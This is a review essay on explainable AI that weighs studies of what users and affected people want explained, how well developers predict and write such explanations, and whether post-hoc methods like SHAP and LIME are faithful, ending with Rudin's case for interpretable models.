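Standards could settle some of these questions, but few developers use them. Eighteen of the 22 interviewees didn't use any to design the parts of a system that users see, and ten either didn't seem to know what an official standard was or named the GDPR, which is a law. When asked what advice they would give a colleague, 14 survey respondents recommended asking someone more experienced and only seven recommended standards.

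Developers also lack tools they fully trust. Of the 19 people who answered Mozilla's question about methods for interpreting models, 12 distrusted the results and seven were sceptical or unsure. Some preferred to use models simple enough to understand directly. When Mozilla's researchers asked about the right way to provide transparency to different groups, half of the participants gave no answer, and in interviews one person called it the "million dollar question".

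Several of Schor and colleagues' respondents wanted examples of good practice, more time or somebody dedicated to the task. One wanted "a clear demand from end user". A respondent to Mozilla's survey saw no meaningful way to provide transparency to the general public, and no demand for it.

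## What users and affected people ask for, and how well developers predict it

A developer who sees no public demand for transparency, like the respondent to Mozilla's survey, could test that belief by letting people ask questions. For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) did this with 24 people who had little or no experience of AI. Half considered an algorithm developed for Austria's public employment service but never put into use. It would have scored job-seekers' chances of finding work from facts such as age, education and nationality, to help counsellors decide what support to offer. The other half considered a wristband that detects falls and monitors older people at home. The participants included counsellors and care workers (likely users of such systems) and job-seekers and retired people (those the systems would affect).

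Each participant had 30 minutes to question a researcher about the system before they had to vote on whether to adopt it. For the first 15 minutes they asked whatever came to mind. After that they could also use a list of questions that earlier researchers had collected from AI practitioners.

| Category | Typical questions | Number asked |
|---|---|---|
| System specifications | Which facts does it consider? What mistakes does it make? | 187 |
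| Usage | How do you operate it? How will it change dealings between counsellor and job-seeker? | 89 |
| Context | Why introduce it? Who is responsible? | 78 |
| Data | Where did the training data come from? Are they safe? | 43 |

The figure for the context category is the sum of its subcategories. Schmude and colleagues give a total of 69, which seems to leave out nine questions about whether it was right to use the system at all.

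The totals exaggerate people's spontaneous interest in technical detail. Most questions about data, and many about specifications, came only after participants had seen the practitioners' list, and some were copied from it word for word. One job-seeker read out the question about what data the system was trained on, then said they didn't understand "trained".

Participants asked on their own about the employment algorithm's inputs. A counsellor asked what "regional labour market" meant, learned that it was also a proxy for where a job-seeker lived, and called this "quite discriminatory". A list of inputs would have prompted the same objection only if it had explained the term.

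### Questions about the people behind a system

Schmude and colleagues found that participants who saw high risks tended to ask about the intentions behind a system, while those who saw low risks asked how it operates. Participants asked what the agency hoped to gain from the employment algorithm and whether counsellors would still listen to job-seekers. They asked about charging the wristband and wearing it in the shower. Of the 31 questions about practical operation, 30 concerned the wristband.

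Perceived risk may not explain the difference in questions, because the comparison is mainly between two very different products. Some questions, such as those about the battery, apply only to the wristband. Participants were also critical of the job agency, which could have made them curious about its motives whatever it was introducing. Eleven of the 12 people who considered the wristband voted for it. Of the 12 who considered the employment algorithm, five voted for it, six voted against it and one declined to vote.

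Focus groups on other products had similar results. Werz, Borowski and Isenhardt (2024), in *Explainability as a Means for Transparency*, asked 26 people to discuss three invented apps, one for choosing investments, one for identifying mushrooms and one for selecting music. Mistakes by the first two could harm users, and participants wanted to know who had built those apps and whether an independent body had checked them. One person asked whether advice not to eat a mushroom came from a neighbour who had scanned an encyclopaedia or from a society for mushroom research. Hardly anyone cared who had made the music app, but people wanted to know what would happen to recordings of their voices. For all three apps, they also wanted reasons for individual results.

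People may ask who built a system because they judge it partly by the people involved. Vereschak and colleagues heard this from both groups they interviewed, seven practitioners and seven affected people. Five of the affected people had applied for jobs, one for a loan, and one had sought access to a service. Practitioners thought that users would trust a system more if they trusted the team that built it, or if other users spoke well of it. One affected person distinguished trust in the system from trust in those who use it, and wanted them at least to disclose its use. Another distrusted decisions made jointly by a person and a machine, because nobody had defined which had priority.

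The refused loan applicant might likewise care less about how the model calculated 25 points than about whether the loan officer can overrule it. But trust in people can be misplaced too. One of the affected people gave the example of Elon Musk and said his admirers trusted his products even when the products didn't benefit them. Several interviewees thought certification would help, but some of the affected people said this depended on who issued the certificate. Vereschak and colleagues did not test whether these beliefs about what influences trust are correct.

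### How the way of asking changes the answer

Results differ for ordinary software. For *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024) asked 84 people about the three programs they had used most recently. They asked what had confused or frustrated people rather than whether they wanted explanations, because earlier research had found that people tend to say yes when asked directly. They identified 315 needs for explanation in the answers.

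About half of these 315 needs (50.5%) were about how to do something, such as sorting emails into folders automatically. Another 30.2% were about the program's behaviour, including crashes and unexpected results. Only 15 (4.8%) were about an algorithm and its output, and another 15 were about privacy.

This is weak evidence that people don't care how algorithms make decisions about them, because most of the programs were messaging apps, office software, social networks and the like, which rarely make decisions such as whether to refuse someone a loan. The result is more relevant to users such as the loan officer, who may need to know how to correct a wrong entry before asking how the model weighs missed payments.

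People show much more enthusiasm for explanations when asked about them directly. In *Human and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper first presented at a conference in 2023, Drzyzga (2026) surveyed 179 students on online degree courses about systems that use personal data to make recommendations. The students rated the importance of six kinds of explanation from 1 to 5. The criteria that led to a result had a median rating of 5, and the other five kinds, including which data the system used and how it evaluated them, each had a median of 4.

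The students therefore wanted both input disclosure and explanations of individual results, and slightly preferred the explanations. But they could call everything important without giving anything up, and their opinions varied widely. A bank that can provide only one of the two would learn more by asking people to choose between them.

The method also affects how many needs people mention. *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (2026) compares results from earlier studies. Participants in an online survey reported about two needs each. Those in focus groups identified about five in 54 minutes, and people interviewed alone identified about 12 in 34 minutes. Developers might therefore conclude that people want less explained if they use a questionnaire than if they conduct interviews.

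However, *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements* (2025) warns developers against overestimating how much explanation users need, and cites research in which explanations made systems harder to use, caused stress or added to users' mental effort.

### Gaps in content

Developers can be wrong about which information people want (a gap in content), how they want it presented (a gap in format), or what they want to do with it (a gap in purpose). For example, a bank might explain its model's weights to a loan applicant who wanted to know how to appeal, or send her a chart when she would have understood a sentence. It might also want loan officers to accept its scores when the officers want help finding the wrong ones.

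Schmude and colleagues' study gives some evidence that the practitioners' list leaves out subjects people ask about. Participants asked 26 kinds of question, 15 of which were not on the list. The list dealt with the model and its data and included none of the 13 kinds about context and usage, such as why an organisation wants the system, who is responsible for it and how people could misuse it.

But practitioners hadn't compiled the list to predict what the public would ask about a job agency. The participants also had to vote on adopting a system, which invites questions about cost and responsibility. In the whole study, they asked only six questions about how the system would handle a particular example, but someone the system had already turned down might ask more about her own case.

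Vereschak and colleagues found a different mismatch. Three of the practitioners thought it important to be open about how they worked, including how they had prepared the data, but none of the affected people mentioned this in connection with trust. Practitioners disagreed about explaining individual recommendations. Three thought it could help people judge a recommendation's quality, one pointed out that we use cars and planes without knowing how they work, and two doubted that ordinary people would understand the explanations. Some affected people also doubted this, and one added that anyone with time to review the explanations would have made the decision themselves.

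Four of the seven affected people were engineers or software developers, so lack of technical knowledge is unlikely to explain all of this scepticism. None of the seven had been affected by the systems these practitioners built, so although the interviews show that the two groups emphasise different things, they don't test whether a developer can predict what the people affected by a particular system will want.

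The largest comparison is a survey by Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*. After excluding anyone who failed more than one attention check, the researchers kept responses from 516 of 743 people chosen to match the US population, 607 of 755 people who do small paid tasks online, and 140 of 175 AI practitioners. Respondents rated the importance of transparency and six other values in invented cases, such as a bank automatically rejecting thousands of loan applications.

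Practitioners rated the importance of transparency 0.09 lower than the public did, on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1. That is about a third of the step between neighbouring answers such as "very" and "extremely" important. The type of system made a bigger difference, as respondents rated transparency 0.16 lower for a film recommendation service than for the bank. When transparency conflicted with safety, all three groups put safety first.

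Jakesch and colleagues defined a transparent system as one whose decisions people can understand. This definition leaves out most input disclosure and documentation. They counted ways to appeal as part of accountability, which more than 60% of the public ranked among their five most important values out of 12. An applicant who mainly wanted her case reviewed again might therefore have chosen accountability instead of transparency.

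This survey is large enough to be good evidence that practitioners and the public differ on average, at least in the US. But the practitioners were volunteers, and most responded to an open call on Twitter. They were also reporting their own values rather than predicting other people's, and somebody who cares little about transparency might still know that applicants care a lot about it. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) adds that the survey could not show why people ranked the values as they did.

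Overall, there is reasonable evidence that developers and other people have different priorities, but only indirect evidence that developers misjudge which facts people want.

### Gaps in format

A study of German dairy farming did ask developers to make predictions. For *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany*, Girmay and Möhrle (2025) invented a program that warns farmers when a cow is at risk of mastitis, an infection of the udder. They designed four ways of explaining a warning:

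- a short text
- a set of rules showing whether each measurement is in the healthy range
- a comparison with the rest of the herd
- a time series showing how the cow's measurements have changed

In an earlier survey, 14 farmers rated how understandable each format was and how much they would trust a system that used it. Girmay and Möhrle then asked 13 people at software companies how farmers would rate the formats. The table gives the medians on a scale from 1 to 5.

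| Format | Understandable: farmers | Understandable: predicted | Trust: farmers | Trust: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Rules | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Herd comparison | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Time series | 4.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 |

The providers' median predictions were right in three of the eight cases and off by half a point in two more. Their two largest errors, of 1.5 points each, were both about the time series. But seven of the eight medians were 4, so the providers hardly distinguished between the formats, and predicting 4 every time would have been slightly more accurate.

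Providers also had to choose the best format for farmers. Six chose the rules, three the text, three the time series and one the herd comparison. Farmers liked the time series best and the rules second. Some providers favoured the text because farm managers have little time, but some farmers thought it contained too little information. Two providers who favoured the rules said these were easy to implement, which is an advantage for developers. Girmay and Möhrle suggest that people who work with code may also find rules especially intuitive.

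Farmers preferred the time series and found it easy to understand, yet gave it the lowest trust rating. Girmay and Möhrle could not explain this. Perhaps farmers liked the charts because the charts let them assess the cow themselves without having to trust the program's assessment. In that case, low trust would be no reason to drop the format. The charts might also have shown ups and downs that made the warnings look doubtful.

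It could equally be chance. A median of 2.5 among 14 farmers means seven gave a rating of 2 or less and seven gave 3 or more. If one of the lower seven had given a 4 instead, the median would have been at least 3. The program was also made up, so nobody can know how much trust it deserved.

The samples are too small to settle much else. If the 13 providers were a random sample, six votes for the rules would be consistent with anything from about 23% to 71% of all providers preferring them. The 14 farmers may not be typical either, so a provider who misjudged their preferences could still be right about German dairy farmers in general. Every format had some supporters among the farmers. Several farmers and one provider wanted to switch between formats, and this may be a safer conclusion than that any one format is best.

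This study is the most direct test of developers' predictions. It gives a plausible example of a gap in format but is too small to show how common such gaps are.

### Gaps in purpose

Developers may provide the right facts in a readable form and still misunderstand what people need them for. For *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals* (2023), Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues followed a team at University Hospital Zurich for about a year as it designed a system for patients who had suffered bleeding around the brain. The system predicted whether a patient would develop a dangerous shortage of blood to the brain within 48 hours.

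The developers wanted doctors and nurses to understand what the model was doing, so the prototype showed how each factor's Shapley value changed over time. A senior doctor told the researchers, "I am not a mathematician", and wanted to know whether the results made clinical sense. If the risk had been high on a certain day, the doctor wanted to know what the staff had done that day and whether the patient actually got worse.

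The clinicians also regarded the model's data as only part of the evidence. A patient who can no longer move an arm may be in serious trouble, but the system could not detect this. One doctor wanted to enter findings from physical examinations so that the system could combine them with the rest of the evidence. Similarly, a loan officer may know about an applicant's hospital stay that is missing from the model's data.

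The developers and clinicians also disagreed about unfamiliar factors. The developers hoped the model would discover new patterns, while the clinicians were more willing to trust it when it agreed with established medical knowledge. When the display showed that a high white blood cell count had raised a patient's risk, one doctor wondered whether this was a random correlation, though another recognised that an unexpected factor might be a real discovery.

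This is the most detailed evidence of a gap in purpose, because the clinicians were reacting to a prototype for their own work. However, it comes from one system at one hospital. Bienefeld and colleagues describe the participants as 112 developers and clinicians, but only four were developers. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites the study as evidence of a general mismatch, but four developers are too few to support that claim.

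Vereschak and colleagues found a similar difference in how people viewed interactive systems. Practitioners thought interaction would let users explore a recommendation and ask for more explanation, but affected people wanted to influence the decision. The loan applicant they interviewed wanted to negotiate and point out things the system had missed, and another person complained of being treated as part of the "statistics".

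Members of the public in four countries also wanted explanations so that they could challenge a decision, do better next time or expose discrimination. Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, held workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the UK and the US, who discussed credit scoring, job applications, stroke diagnosis and law enforcement. One American participant said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Some participants also saw an explanation as a sign of respect.

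Woodruff and colleagues use "negotiability" to mean the ability to go beyond formal criteria and work flexibly around a system. Many participants thought only a human could offer this, because a machine would apply its criteria rigidly. They saw less need for an explanation when the reason was obvious, as with a fine for driving through a red light, or when they wouldn't understand the explanation.

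These purposes differ from debugging and user adoption, which developers often have in mind. The comparison is loose because the researchers asked the two groups different questions and the workshop materials encouraged participants to weigh transparency against accuracy. Still, both the affected people in Vereschak and colleagues' interviews and the public in these workshops wanted some influence over the decision. An explanation gives them that influence only if someone is willing to reconsider the decision.

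### Whether people want what helps them

People may not benefit from getting what they ask for. At the start of the Zurich project, the clinicians agreed with the developers that explanations were important, but when the clinicians used the prototype, they found the Shapley values unhelpful. A survey at the start would have supported a feature they later rejected.

People may also prefer a format they misread. Schmude and colleagues cite a study by Szymanski and others in which non-experts preferred visual explanations to text but had trouble interpreting them correctly. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer* warns that a persuasive explanation can create unwarranted trust even when the advice is wrong. If the loan officer's favourite screen made every score look convincing, it would be worse than a less popular one that revealed the doubtful cases.

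Some requests are reasonable but risky to grant. A doctor in Zurich wanted to know whether the predicted risk would fall after a particular drug. Bienefeld and colleagues point out that the model had learned only correlations, so a drug that lowered the predicted risk might not lower the actual risk, as in Wachter and colleagues' diabetes example. This matters less to a loan applicant, who gets the loan if her score rises, than to a patient, who needs the actual risk to fall.

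Feeling better informed doesn't show that an explanation worked, either. After questioning the researcher, nine of Schmude and colleagues' participants were more confident in their decision, but only four thought they understood the system better and six thought they understood it less. One of the six said, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." That could be progress, if the person had overestimated their understanding before, or it could be confusion. The study can't distinguish the two because it relied on participants' own ratings and didn't test what they had learned.

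Werz and colleagues note a related problem with focus groups, which record what people say rather than what they do. Users of online services, for example, often say that privacy matters to them but show little concern for it in practice.

People can also fail to ask for useful information because they don't know it exists. Several participants in Schmude and colleagues' study felt that they were missing information but couldn't say what it was. Participants asked about mistakes and limitations without help, but nobody asked how reliable the predictions were until they had seen the practitioners' list. A bank that gave its loan officers only what they asked for might never tell them how often the model is right.

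## Whether developers can write explanations that users understand

A developer who knows what a patient or loan applicant wants to know must still explain it in words that person understands. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers can do this by having 194 graduate students explain a medical device to nurses and patients.

The device was imaginary but similar to products already on sale. It screened for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes, by grading a photograph of the eye from 0 (no disease) to 4 (severe). It also used the patient's age and gender. Nurses or trained volunteers would operate it in mobile clinics and patients' homes.

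The students were taking a course on software engineering and machine learning. Of those in the course, 63% had some experience as data scientists, from jobs, internships or research, and 29% had worked in industry as data scientists or software engineers. They had four hours of teaching on explanation and transparency, mostly about technical tools. In a task meant to take about eight hours, each student wrote a general account of the device, like a handbook, and an explanation of one person's result, like a printed handout.

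In the first experiment, 124 students each received one of six versions of a transparency policy. The short versions had one sentence from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which calls for plain-language documentation and clear explanations of outcomes. The long versions added a list of requirements, such as describing the system's limits and writing for untrained readers at an eighth-grade level (about age 13). Policies of each length either stated no purpose or stated one of two, helping people work with AI or preserving their dignity. The students chose their own audience and assessed their own compliance.

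In the second experiment, all 70 students received the long list and lost marks if they didn't comply. Nahar and colleagues also told them to write the handbook for nurses and volunteers, and the handout for patients.

### What the policy changed

The wording of the policy made little difference. Students in every group tended to report the model's accuracy, although only the long versions required it. They rarely named the organisation responsible for the device, although every version required it. The stated purpose had no detectable effect. Nahar and colleagues conclude that students mostly wrote about what they already understood.

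Marking raised compliance with almost every requirement, but many students still neglected some of them. Only 20% of students in the second experiment reported which personal data the device had used, and 47% gave a way to report misuse or harm.

Nahar and colleagues judged that readers would still need machine-learning expertise to understand about 88% of the solutions in the two experiments. Among the patient handouts, the share was 87.7% without enforcement and 85.7% with it.

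| Fault | Example | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Even experts couldn't interpret it, or it was technically wrong | A chart of unnamed internal variables | 7% of handouts, about 12% of handbooks |
| Readers need machine-learning expertise | "Confusion matrix", "kappa" | 88% of all solutions |
| Patients need medical expertise | "Microaneurysms" | 22% of handouts |
| It ignores how people will use the device | No advice on what the patient should do next | 66% of all solutions |

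Only the last fault became significantly less common with enforcement, mainly in the handbooks. In the second experiment, 24% of handbooks and 79% of handouts still had it. But Nahar and colleagues had also told these students whom to write for, which may explain some of the improvement.

### A failed handout and a good one

One student used SHAP to calculate how much each pixel of the eye photograph had contributed to the result, but printed only the numbers for the top row of pixels, with no picture or labels. Neither a patient nor an eye specialist could learn anything from this.

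Few solutions were this bad. Almost half of the handouts showed the photograph with some areas highlighted but didn't explain what was significant about them.

In a much better handout, a student told the patient that the scan showed a serious form of the disease, in which abnormal new blood vessels were growing in the retina and could damage the patient's sight. The student also told the patient to see an eye specialist urgently. This passage didn't mention how the model worked, which the patient didn't need to know.

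Even so, this passage would probably have failed the policy's reading test. Only four handouts passed, and no student passed on both the handout and the handbook. Nahar and colleagues measured reading level with the Flesch–Kincaid formula:

$$\text{grade}=0.39\times\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}+11.8\times\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}-15.59$$

The good passage has 41 words, three sentences and about 74 syllables, so it scores at about grade 11. Replacing the disease's full name with "damage from diabetes" would only lower it to about grade 9. The formula gives a higher grade for long words even when a patient needs to know them, so the reading test probably makes the handouts look worse than they were, but the 88% figure doesn't depend on that test.

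Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that people were more likely to misinterpret explanations that were easy to understand. They inferred information that the explanations didn't contain and were overconfident about it. For example, a loan applicant who learns that she was refused because of missed payments might conclude that her income didn't affect her score. A good test of an explanation would therefore check for false conclusions as well as for understanding.

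### How far the results apply to working developers

Nahar and colleagues judged the explanations themselves and didn't test them on nurses or patients. They knew the subject well, having interviewed clinicians, patients and regulators and attended diabetes conferences over two years. Two raters agreed closely when they assessed the same 40 solutions. But agreement between researchers doesn't show whether patients would understand the explanations, and Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that their background may have made them more critical than the average user.

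The students also had no access to clinicians and no lessons about the disease. Developers at a medical device company would normally know more about it and might have a designer to help them. But the students had just studied explanation, so they may have been better prepared than many working developers. The experiments are good evidence about early-career developers who have only a policy and some software tools, but they don't show that a team with a designer and a nurse would do as badly.

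Most students recognised that writing in plain language was difficult. One objected that "perfect English and documentation skills aren't typically required of software experts". Few mentioned how hard it is to know what a nurse or patient would want explained, and many claimed to have met requirements that they had clearly missed. That is a bad sign for rules that rely on developers to check their own compliance, as the EU's AI Act largely does.

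### Developers who misread their own tools

Developers may also misunderstand the output they are trying to explain. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists examining a model that predicted whether Americans earned more than $50,000 a year. Some used SHAP, while others used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate score for each input, so people can see directly from charts how it works.

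Kaur and colleagues included six common problems for the participants to find. For example, they changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. Four of the 11 participants noticed. One saw the jump and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found about 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

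The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others did, but were about as willing to deploy it. Roughly two-thirds of all participants considered the model ready for use.

In the survey, 5.6% of participants accurately described what the score on a chart of an individual prediction meant, and 54.6% didn't understand it at all. Participants read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's, which is a reason to choose a simpler model where possible. More experienced participants read the charts better and were more cautious about deployment.

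Later work has found no easy solution. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), most of the ten practitioners could answer questions with a new tool, although they struggled with background concepts. The paper recommends good tutorials even for experts, but the participants in Kaur and colleagues' study had tutorials too. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) found that the interactive features designers sometimes add to make people think more carefully didn't help either. Naqvi and colleagues (2026) describe the tools' record in practice as "mixed success".

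According to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), practitioners increasingly customise SHAP and LIME explanations to highlight what matters most to their audience. This is more than most of Nahar and colleagues' students did, but it doesn't guarantee that the audience will understand the explanations.

### Asking users first

The most obvious remedy is to ask the intended readers what they need. Developers' guesses can be wrong. In *What is Interpretable?* (2018), 30 computer scientists predicted how confident doctors would be in a decision-support system, and their predictions differed from the ratings of 14 doctors who had used it.

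Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, propose building explanations around users' questions in four steps:

1. Designers ask users what they would want to know about the system, why, and what a good answer would look like.
2. They group similar questions and decide which groups matter most.
3. Designers and engineers choose a technique to answer each group. A feature attribution might answer "Why this result?", and a counterfactual explanation "How could it be different?"
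4. They build a prototype, compare it with what users said they needed, and revise it.

The researchers tried this with a team designing a system to predict medical emergencies, such as unplanned hospital stays. Nine doctors and research nurses asked 54 questions. All nine wanted to know why a patient was at risk, six asked how to reduce the risk, five asked about the training data, and four asked about the model's performance, mainly where it might be unreliable.

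The first prototype listed the factors that would lower a patient's predicted risk most if they changed. Some, such as a past visit to the emergency department, were useless as advice. The team remembered that one participant had asked for practical suggestions and said, "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July". It excluded factors that nobody could change and, with advice from healthcare experts, linked others to practical help, such as programmes for quitting smoking.

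The evidence that this change made the design more useful is the team's own judgement, though the claim is plausible. Liao and colleagues withheld the final system and the last round of user research for commercial reasons, and they didn't compare their process with another one. The team also included several specialists in explainable AI, who might have spotted the problem without the interviews.

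If a team can't reach users, Liao and colleagues suggest working from a list of 50 questions collected from designers. But that list left out many of the questions people asked in Schmude and colleagues' study, so a team that relies on it could overlook the same things the designers did.

### Interviews, focus groups and surveys

Teams that can reach users have to decide how to ask them. *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements* compares three methods at a German IT consulting company, where employees described what they needed explained in their personnel management software. The table shows the results from before the researchers gave participants a list of possible kinds of need.

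| Method | Participants | Different needs found | Needs per hour of people's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus group | 6 | 19 | 6 |
| Interviews | 9 | 96 | 13 |
| Online survey | 188 | 327 | 9 |

Interviews found the most needs for the time people spent on them, while the survey found the most in total. The three methods also found different needs, with only one need common to all three.

Interviews worked best when people spoke freely first and saw the list afterwards. These interviewees named an average of 14.8 different needs each, compared with 11.7 for those who saw the list at the start. Each group had only nine people, so the difference may not hold elsewhere.

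This is useful evidence about how to collect needs, but the researchers didn't write explanations to meet them or test whether more interviews would lead to better explanations. Counting needs also gives a minor question about a menu the same weight as one that could change somebody's decision. Some of the needs were for features the software lacked rather than for explanations.

Teams may not be able to tell from users' expertise how much detail they want, so they may still need to ask. *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail* (Obaidi, Fischbach and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 58 users of office software and web browsers. They generally preferred short texts with a moderate amount of detail, and how much they knew about the software didn't predict how much detail they wanted. Respondents were mostly students and the researchers' contacts, and the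 survey recorded their preferences rather than their understanding.

### Designing and testing in stages

Asking people what they want isn't enough if they change their minds when they see the result, as the clinicians in Zurich did about Shapley values. Eiband, Schneider and colleagues (2018), in *Bringing Transparency Design into Practice*, developed a five-stage process that ends with a test of users' understanding. They worked with Freeletics, whose app creates personal workout plans. Some users didn't realise that the app gave them easy workouts so that they could recover, so they did two or three days of exercise in one session and risked injury.

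The team first worked out with the company's experts how the algorithm chose workouts. In the second stage, the team interviewed 14 users about how they thought the algorithm worked. None knew that the app used six months of workout times to place them in a "performance class", which affected how hard their workouts were. They also didn't know that their plans followed a 12-week cycle.

In the third stage, 11 people sorted 19 cards with possible explanations and chose the most interesting and helpful ones. The team then designed two prototypes and, in the final stage, tested them on groups of seven and nine users. Of these 16 users, 15 understood the training cycle correctly or mostly correctly, and 14 understood the performance classes to the same standard.

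This is better evidence than Liao and colleagues offer, because users had to show what they understood. The improvement also seems too large to be chance, since none of the earlier interviewees had known about either feature. But the study had no comparison group, and participants explored the prototype with a researcher before answering questions about it. Several overlooked the buttons that led to more detailed explanations, so people using the app at home might learn less. Eiband and colleagues didn't measure trust or check whether users stopped overtraining.

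The study also cannot show that all five stages were necessary. A developer might have achieved a similar result by just adding a sentence about recovery to each easy workout. The full process took eight people six months of weekly work, and lack of time is already the obstacle developers mention most.

### Training and automated feedback

Nahar and colleagues suggest some remedies that need fewer resources. Developers could revise their drafts with different readers in mind, or practise explaining to people who play patients, as medical students do. Language models could also play the patient or criticise a draft. The researchers didn't test any of these ideas, and they found language models unreliable for part of their assessment of the work by students in their study. Newer models may do better, but a team would still need to check the models' criticism against what real patients understand.

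None of these studies directly compared explanations that developers wrote with and without a remedy. Researchers could test this fairly by repeating the eye-screening task with working developers and giving a random half of them access to nurses and patients. They would then show the handouts to other patients and ask them what their result meant and what they should do next.

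## Whether an explanation is true to the system

People can't tell from the wording of an explanation whether it is faithful to the model. A patient could understand every word of a handout and still be misinformed about how a device reached its result. A bank might tell a refused loan applicant that missed payments lowered her score when the model had relied mostly on her postcode. She would probably believe it, because missed payments are a sensible reason to refuse a loan.

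### Methods that disagree

SHAP, LIME and similar methods examine a model after it has been built, and data scientists often try several on the same decision. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

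The interviewees expected the numbers to differ, since the methods use different scales. They cared about which factors ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the result. Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these concerns.

In a hypothetical example, one method ranks missed payments first, income second and loan size third, and shows all three lowering the applicant's score. Another swaps the first two and shows loan size raising the score.

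| Measure | What it compares | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top factors that are in both lists | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share in both lists at the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share in both lists with the same direction | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and direction | 0 |
| Rank correlation | How well the two orders match, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
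| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of factors in the same order | 2/3 |

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on models trained on records of criminal defendants, loan applications, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants, so factors near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally stronger for loan applications, which had 20 inputs instead of seven. On news articles, where every word is an input, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. But LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which regions of a photograph mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

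The researchers also showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

SHAP can even give different explanations of the same decision, because the software usually compares an applicant with a random sample of other people, and the result can change with the sample. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose loan application is rejected by a model. In the first run, the top three factors are the loan amount, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In the second, they are her savings, current account and credit history, although neither the model nor her data has changed. Alice might respond to the first list by asking for a smaller loan and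 to the second by saving more. Hwang and colleagues found such instability in several datasets, even for high-confidence predictions. They used samples of 100 people, as SHAP's tutorials often do, and cite earlier work in which larger samples gave more stable results.

SHAP and LIME define a factor's contribution differently, so both can be calculated correctly and still disagree. Agreement between them doesn't prove that they are right. *XALIGN* (2026) treats it as evidence that a result is not an artefact of one technique, but not as proof that the model has learned a correct or causal relationship. Some agreement is also expected by chance. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, found that SHAP and LIME shared 80% of their top ten factors in a credit model with 17 inputs, but two random lists would share about 59%.

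Such explanations may also give an applicant weaker grounds for a complaint than she thinks. If LIME shows that a higher income lowered her score, the model is probably wrong somewhere. But according to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), this does not show that the model is wrong in her case.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Developers can avoid unfaithful explanations by using a model that people can read directly, such as a short scorecard or a few rules. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that they should do this whenever a decision has serious consequences for people.

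Many explanation methods build a second, simpler model that imitates the original. Rudin points out that if the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. An imperfect imitation must be wrong in some cases. If it matches the original 90% of the time, a person who receives an explanation can't tell whether their case is among the other 10%.

An explanation drawn from an accurate imitation of a model can still be false. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the US data Rudin has studied, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions from race. The explanation would then be that a defendant is high-risk because he is black, even though the first model doesn't use race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it analysed COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole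 decisions. Rudin prefers to call such results "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

A readable model also makes it easier to notice what is missing. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know this. It also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their records.

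Rudin argues that readable models are not necessarily less accurate, contrary to common belief. Three rules based on age and past crimes predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS did. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and the team gained more from interpreting the results and correcting the data.

The argument that explanations must be wrong applies most strongly to methods that imitate a model across many cases. A counterfactual explanation is a narrower claim. If the bank tells the applicant that she would have scored 50 without the missed payments, the bank can check this by running the model on her data with the missed payments removed.

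### Objections to readable models

The usual objection to readable models is that some tasks need complex ones. Rudin accepts this is possible, but had not come across a high-stakes decision that required a completely unreadable model. In credit scoring, Pratama and Tseng call the advantage of complex models over simple ones "material but not overwhelming". Out of 1,422 defaults, their combination of five models missed only six fewer than a random forest, which is simpler but still hard to read. The objection is more convincing for photographs and free text. Developers can make image models partly readable, as Rudin argues, but nobody could write a short scorecard for grading a photograph of an eye.

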